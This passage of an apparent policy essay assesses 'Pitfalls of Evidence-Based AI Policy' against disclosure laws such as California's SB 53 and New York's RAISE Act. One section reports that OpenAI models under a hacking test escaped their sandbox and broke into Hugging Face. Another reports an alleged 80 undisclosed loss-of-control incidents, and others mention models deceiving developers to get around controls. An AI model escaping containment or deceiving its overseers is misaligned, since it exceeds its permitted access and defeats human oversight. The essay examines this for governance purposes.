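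More developers will also have to do the paperwork. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. A government could easily register 165 models, but arranging 165 independent risk assessments would be much harder. Casper et al.'s word "negligible" fits registration better than it fits the rest of their list.

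### The 7D effect

Documents change little if nobody with a reason to object reads them. Casper and colleagues expect their objectives to do more than produce paperwork because of what they call the "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangerous Deeds", or 7D effect. "Discoverable" is a legal term for material that the other side in a lawsuit can demand to see.

Companies currently have a reason not to write dangers down. The paper quotes advice from the legal website FindLaw in which an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw, creating evidence for a later lawsuit. The paper's example of a company that lost this way is Ford, in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), a decision of the California Court of Appeal. In May 1972, a six-month-old Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway and was hit from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto caught fire, fatally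 burning its driver, Lilly Gray, and severely burning Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger who survived.

Ford's crash tests showed that the fuel tank could rupture at 21 miles per hour. Changes costing $15.30 per car would have made it safe at 34 to 38 miles per hour. Internal reports, including one from April 1971 on the savings from delaying even minimal fixes, helped show what managers knew. The jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million, and the appeal court upheld that judgment.

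If records were mandatory, every developer would have to describe its risks and precautions. Regulators would see the full text, and a court could compare a defendant's documents with those of its competitors. A developer with visibly worse precautions would be easier to sue, so each would have a reason to keep up with the most careful.

*Grimshaw* supports this reasoning, but it also shows the limits of relying on documents alone. Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash tests, was the main witness on what managers knew, and the reports corroborated his testimony. Protecting people like Copp may matter as much as requiring records. The court also noted that the Pinto had far less crushable space behind the rear axle than any other American model. Lawyers could therefore already compare a product with its rivals, and the paper's twelfth objective would extend this practice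 to safety paperwork.

Ford's records hurt it because they showed that it had known of the danger and sold the car unchanged. A company that records a danger and then fixes it is in a better position. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough records reduce the legal exposure of careful AI developers. They also cite a 1932 US case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Courts would need to apply that principle to AI, or companies would be protected whenever their peers were equally careless.

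A developer that must record the dangers it knows of also has a reason not to run tests that could reveal more, much as Meta's lawyers allegedly advised researchers not to gather sensitive data. Mandatory risk assessments would help only if someone other than the developer helped decide what they covered.

The effect also depends on whether litigants can obtain the records. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, reviewed lawsuits over AI and other automated systems and found that litigants often cannot. A litigant has to justify a request for evidence, but the facts that would justify it are often in the evidence itself. Courts declined to order the release of the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA samples, in 21 of the 24 proceedings in which one side sought it. Companies guard internal documentation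 especially closely, because it reveals design decisions that outsiders could hardly infer.

Published safety documents might give litigants enough information to justify asking for more. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey case, the defence won access to TrueAllele's code partly by pointing to a flaw in a similar program. An audit had found that flaw after another court ordered the release of that program's code. But in a 2015 California case, published descriptions of TrueAllele's method counted against the defence, because the court reasoned that someone who already understood the method had less need of the code. A redacted safety report could similarly help an AI developer resist further disclosure.

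In the cases Cen and colleagues examined, when courts compelled disclosure and it exposed clear flaws, the result was often a settlement. The prospect of paying a settlement gives a company some reason to be careful, but a settlement produces no ruling on what went wrong, which is a real loss for a policy meant primarily to produce evidence. However, both DNA cases involved criminal defendants challenging the prosecution's evidence, and someone suing an AI developer under a law that required safety records might do better.

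### Burden and slippery slopes

Casper and colleagues anticipate the complaint that 15 objectives would be too much work. They reply that paperwork is generally far less work than substantive regulation, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments and staged deployments (releasing a system to a few users before the rest). Staged deployment is not among the 15 objectives, however, and requiring it would come close to substantive regulation.

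The reply also weakens their own argument. The more the leading developers do already, the less new information a law would get from them, so much of the gain would have to come from letting outsiders read and check the results. Smaller developers that have made no such commitments would supply more new information, and the law would also burden them more.

Another worry is that the information would lead to stricter rules or to liability. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if people examined the evidence and chose that outcome, and that it would be "very precarious" to argue for protecting a democratic society from information about what it consumes. This is a good answer about legislation but a less complete one about liability. The 7D effect works by making developers fear lawsuits over what their documents show, so liability is part of how the policy is supposed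 to work, and an estimate of the policy's burden should include it.

### When disclosure fails

A harder objection is that disclosure rules may produce little useful evidence. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue this about training data in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. A main example is California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of the data they used. Rishi Bommasani and Daniel Ho co-wrote both this study and "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy".

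Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell first object that the rules require developers to disclose the wrong facts. AB 2013 makes a developer state whether its training data include personal information. But people who want to know whether a model was trained on their own information would need a way to query the data, which no current policy requires.

Enforcement is often weak as well. Shen and colleagues cite the nutrition label, which the paper itself uses as an example of process regulation. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their content of vitamins A and C. The agency later gave up random checks, and from 1998 to 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the state law that would probably apply sets penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits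 to using copyrighted work may face a much more expensive lawsuit, so it may do better to break the disclosure law. This reverses the 7D effect, because fear of the courts will encourage honest records only if the penalty for an omission is larger than the liability that disclosure would create.

Even accurate disclosure may fail to improve behaviour. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for over-reporting it than for omitting it. Shen and colleagues expect some AI developers to comply just as unhelpfully by listing thousands of data sources or describing them all as publicly available online content.

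These failures compound, so a rule that is moderately bad at everything can be nearly worthless. In the earlier calculation, suppose that a warning comes in time only if the rule requires the developer to report the right fact, the developer reports it truthfully and somebody acts on it. If each of these has a 63% chance, *q* is about 25% and the rule is worth $5 million. If each has a 20% chance, *q* falls to 0.8% and the rule is worth $160,000. These numbers are again only illustrative.

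Food labels are an imperfect guide to frontier AI. American regulators face hundreds of thousands of claims on food packaging, but at most a few hundred AI models would cross the thresholds in the 2028 forecast. Labels are also for shoppers, whereas Casper and colleagues want full documents to go to government specialists. Governments that hire those specialists and let them impose real penalties could avoid much of the trouble with enforcement, but they could still ask for the wrong facts. Casper and colleagues present neutrality between risks as a merit, but a rule designed for every risk may require facts too general to reveal any of them. Shen and colleagues advise legislators to choose a clear objective and then require the facts that serve it.

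"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" calls for timely reports of "substantial incidents" but does not define them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that laws and reporting frameworks define incidents differently. The EU's AI Act mostly limits "serious incidents" to harm that has occurred, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. The European Commission's initial reporting form briefly covers what went wrong and the likely cause, while a framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, requires detailed categories of cause. These differences make it harder to compare reports and find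 patterns in them.

Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for reporting AI near misses, though some other dangerous industries routinely collect such reports. When hot gas damaged seals on shuttle flights before Challenger, those were near misses, and a definition of incidents limited to serious harm would probably have excluded them. Sidhu and colleagues add that collecting reports is not enough to learn from them. Investigators also need logs of what a system did and records of its safeguards and later design changes. The paper's documentation duties would supply some of these, so incident reporting is likely to be more useful alongside them.

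## Replies to the paper and the laws passed since

Little published criticism appears to address "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" directly. The 2025 position paper *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* cites it, as do two documents written partly by people "Pitfalls" had criticised. Those two documents are the closest thing to a reply, because they show how much of its argument the people it criticised would accept.

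### What the criticised researchers proposed

In their July 2025 article in *Science*, Bommasani and 19 co-authors concede that people have at times used evidence-based policy to justify inaction, and they give the tobacco and fossil fuel industries as examples. They cite the paper in the same sentence, but for the separate claim that such policy has sometimes led to bad outcomes for society. They do not suggest that their own earlier article encouraged delay.

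Bommasani and colleagues make many of the same recommendations as Casper and colleagues. They want governments to require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to officials, and to monitor harm after release. They go further on outside research, where they want governments to provide legal protection to people who probe AI systems. Casper and colleagues would only require developers to record whatever legal protection they offer these people, so a developer that offers none could comply by saying so.

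They would only "incentivize" testing before release, which the paper would require, even though they mention press reports that companies were cutting the time for such tests. They also don't propose a register of models, records of computing power or shutdown procedures, or comparison of documents in court. Without a register, a government may not know about a powerful model that its developer uses only internally.

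The two groups still disagree about marginal risk and thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues want research to focus on marginal risk, and they warn against relying entirely on training compute or cost to decide which developers a rule covers. The disagreement over thresholds is small, because the paper defends compute thresholds mainly for registration.

The *Science* article also recommends stronger defences outside AI companies, such as better cybersecurity and controls on the sale of biological materials. These would be useful even if AI turned out to add little to the risk. They are missing from the paper's list, and its choice between substantive and process regulation doesn't cover them because both kinds of rule apply to developers.

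Narayanan and Kapoor moved closer to the paper's position in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They still reject policy based on estimates of the probability of catastrophe, and they prefer measures that make society more resilient whatever happens. But they treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself, and accept that monitoring AI in use may require regulation as well as research funding. They call such rules "evidence-seeking policies", the paper's term.

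The strongest opposition to new rules now rests on arguments other than a lack of evidence. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, arguing that differing state rules would burden companies and hold back American AI. California's laws are among the task force's targets, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Someone could hold this view no matter how strong the evidence of harm was, so a policy of gathering evidence does not address it.

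### The California report

The working group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. The report cites the paper twice, both times together with the *Science* article, in support of "evidence-generating policy". Like Casado, the group tells policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, but it draws the opposite conclusion from the lack of evidence about that risk, which it sees as a reason to look for policies that would produce more evidence.

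The working group also used tobacco and oil companies as case studies, but said it was not suggesting that AI companies shared their motives. Some people who commented on the draft still objected, pointing out that AI companies, unlike tobacco companies, publish safety reports and invite outside testing. That distinction was fair, but it depends on the companies keeping their promises. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a 2026 finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points.

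The working group improved on the paper's treatment of whistleblowers by suggesting that protection might cover reports of dangerous conduct that violates a company's policy but not the law.

The working group also raised a legal problem that the paper does not discuss. Compulsory disclosure can count as compelled speech under the First Amendment, and American courts are more likely to uphold it when the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A register of models or a record of computing power would probably meet that standard. Reports on a system's risks to society involve far more judgment, so they may be the easiest to challenge, though regulators would probably learn the most from them.

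Incident reporting may also cost governments more than the paper implies, since its discussion of burdens considers only developers. The working group cited an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years on compulsory reports of cyber incidents, though it thought the benefits would probably be far larger. A scheme for a few AI developers would be much cheaper, but someone would still have to read the reports. The working group also warned that many people fail to file reports even when the law requires it.

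To avoid overwhelming regulators with reports, the working group advised starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event and widening it later.

### The scorecard

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues scored seven jurisdictions against their 15 objectives, giving full, partial or no marks. The totals below include proposals.

| Jurisdiction | Fully met | Partly met | Basis for the marks |
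|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | AI Act |
| China | 3 | 7 | Rules in force, except one partial mark for a proposal |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 |
| Brazil | 3 | 3 | A bill that only the Senate had passed |
| United States | 1 | 2 | Government safety institute; both partial marks for proposals |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | Government AI institute |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | Government AI institute |

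Together the seven jurisdictions earned 21 full marks out of a possible 105, and three of those were for Brazil's unfinished bill. None fully met three objectives that the 7D effect depends on: independent risk assessment, access to documents, and comparison of documents in court. No jurisdiction had even partly adopted the last of these.

The scorecard counts rules rather than the evidence governments have gathered. The UK gets a single mark for an institute that has tested many leading models before release under voluntary agreements, but the UK may have learned more about those models than some governments with more rules.

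Several of these laws have since taken effect. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Its safety chapter generally calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, which brings the EU closer to fully meeting the paper's objective of independent assessment, but the full reports go to the Commission, not the public. Meta refused to sign the code. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

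South Korea's act took effect in January 2026, but the government will not impose fines for at least the first year. China's detailed labelling rules for AI-generated content have applied since September 2025, but China already had full marks for labelling. The UK still has no dedicated AI law, and the US Congress had passed no law regulating frontier AI by early December 2026, though members had proposed several.

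American states have done more. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, which advances the paper's objectives on risk plans and incident reporting. The act takes effect in 2027, so it has not yet produced any evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into practice, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) say that California's law inspired both New York's framework and a similar one in Illinois.

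### California's SB 53

California's law is the best test so far of the paper's proposal, because it is mostly process regulation and has been in force since January 2026. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill's new provisions drew on the working group's recommendations. The paper's argument can therefore be traced through the working group to the statute, although two shared citations are weak evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

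The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they protect their models from theft, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, according to the state emergency office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

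On the paper's scale, SB 53 would earn roughly four full marks, for internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, security measures and incident reporting. It would earn about four partial marks:

- **Basic information:** developers must state a model's intended uses, but not its scale.
- **Independent assessment:** large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they need not use any.
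- **Access to documents:** the public can read the frameworks, but the California Legislature exempted incident reports and assessments of internal use from the state's public records law.
- **Whistleblowers:** late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection, as Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported. The law's specific protections cover employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices a danger may have to rely on older, more general laws.

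SB 53 does not require registration, records of computing power, documented shutdown procedures or regular reports on how people use a model after release. A separate California law deals with watermarks.

### Incidents during development

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, said an attacker had broken into its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had done it. According to KQED, OpenAI had switched off the models' usual safety filters to test how well they could hack, and the models escaped the isolated test environment. At least one of the models was unreleased. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to its test.

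SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the part about models that deceive their developers does not apply during an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach fell below the law's reporting threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 might have covered it, because that bill's definition of an incident included a model acting in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

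Starting with a narrow definition, as the working group advised, therefore avoided a flood of trivial reports but also left out an event that any regulator would have wanted to hear about. The paper's undefined term "substantial incidents" would have been vague enough to include that event, though a developer could have disputed this.

The breach is good evidence for the paper's view that registration should include systems that no customer can use. But from registration alone, the state would have learned only that the model existed. The paper's monitoring objective would not have helped either, because it begins after deployment. Close monitoring was missing during testing. A reporting deadline that runs from discovery is of little use if the developer is slow to discover what its models have done.

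Nobody outside the companies knows how common such events are. When KQED reported on the breach, only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, but other developers may have had failures they didn't disclose. OpenAI later released six more reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

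### What the rules have revealed so far

The incident reports that developers file under SB 53 are confidential, so the public cannot look up how many there have been. The state must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether a low number of reports would mean few incidents, a narrow definition of an incident or poor compliance.

The published frameworks have been more useful, because they give outsiders something to compare with a company's conduct. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken the law with a model release, which the company disputed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In another complaint that September, the Midas Project said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its latest models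 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

This is a modest version of the 7D effect, with a watchdog in place of a court. It also reveals a weakness in SB 53. The law lets a large developer write its own framework and then imposes a penalty of up to $1 million each time the developer violates it, so a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell hoped that public documents would start a race to the top, but this rule gives companies a reason to keep those documents vague.

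The largest enforcement action so far appears to rest on older law. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, reported that the claims are for public nuisance and unfair competition, and that the suit alleges at least 80 undisclosed incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its models. Mills counts the Hugging Face breach among them, although OpenAI disclosed it in July. No court has yet tested the allegations. If they are even roughly right, most of the known incidents stayed hidden from the public despite voluntary disclosure and SB 53.

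### Outside evaluators

In autumn 2026 two developers gave outsiders more access than any of these American laws required. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Mills, it did so on the day California sued. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

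Anthropic's arrangement gives one evaluator a broad view, while OpenAI's brings in more organisations with more kinds of expertise. Both come close to the paper's objective on independent assessment, and people working inside a company may notice what a formal report leaves out. But each company chose its evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement. The paper's concern about selective disclosure also applies to the developers that have announced no similar arrangement. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for its work with outside testers, and gave failing overall grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

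California has begun to build a system of outside checks, but it is still voluntary for developers. SB 813, signed in 2026, lets the state approve organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors from 2029. Moses points out that neither law requires developers to be audited. Technology trade associations opposed SB 813 anyway, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. If someone later sues over harm, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. This is the closest California has come to the paper's proposal that courts compare developers' safety documents, since a court could consider whether a defendant had sought independent verification.

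### From reporting to limits

The incidents have moved the debate beyond reporting. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards", according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported that Newsom's order, issued in September, revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

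The Governor of California published the resulting recommendations on 18 November in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include wider incident reporting and compulsory independent testing throughout development, both of which fit the paper's list. They also include baseline safety standards set by the state, power to order an emergency shutdown, and power to cap the use of AI that designs its own successors. These last three are substantive regulation, and the legislature has not yet enacted them. Alondra Nelson, who co-wrote both "A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy" and the *Science* article, was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations.

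Casper and colleagues predicted that if process rules led to stricter ones, it would be because the evidence persuaded people. Evidence does seem to have persuaded Newsom, but the public learned of the incident that drew the most attention from its victim and then from OpenAI, not from a report required by SB 53. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still consider SB 53 a critical first step, and say California must now make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They disclose that one of their report's writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report, has since joined Anthropic, and that an adviser, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI.
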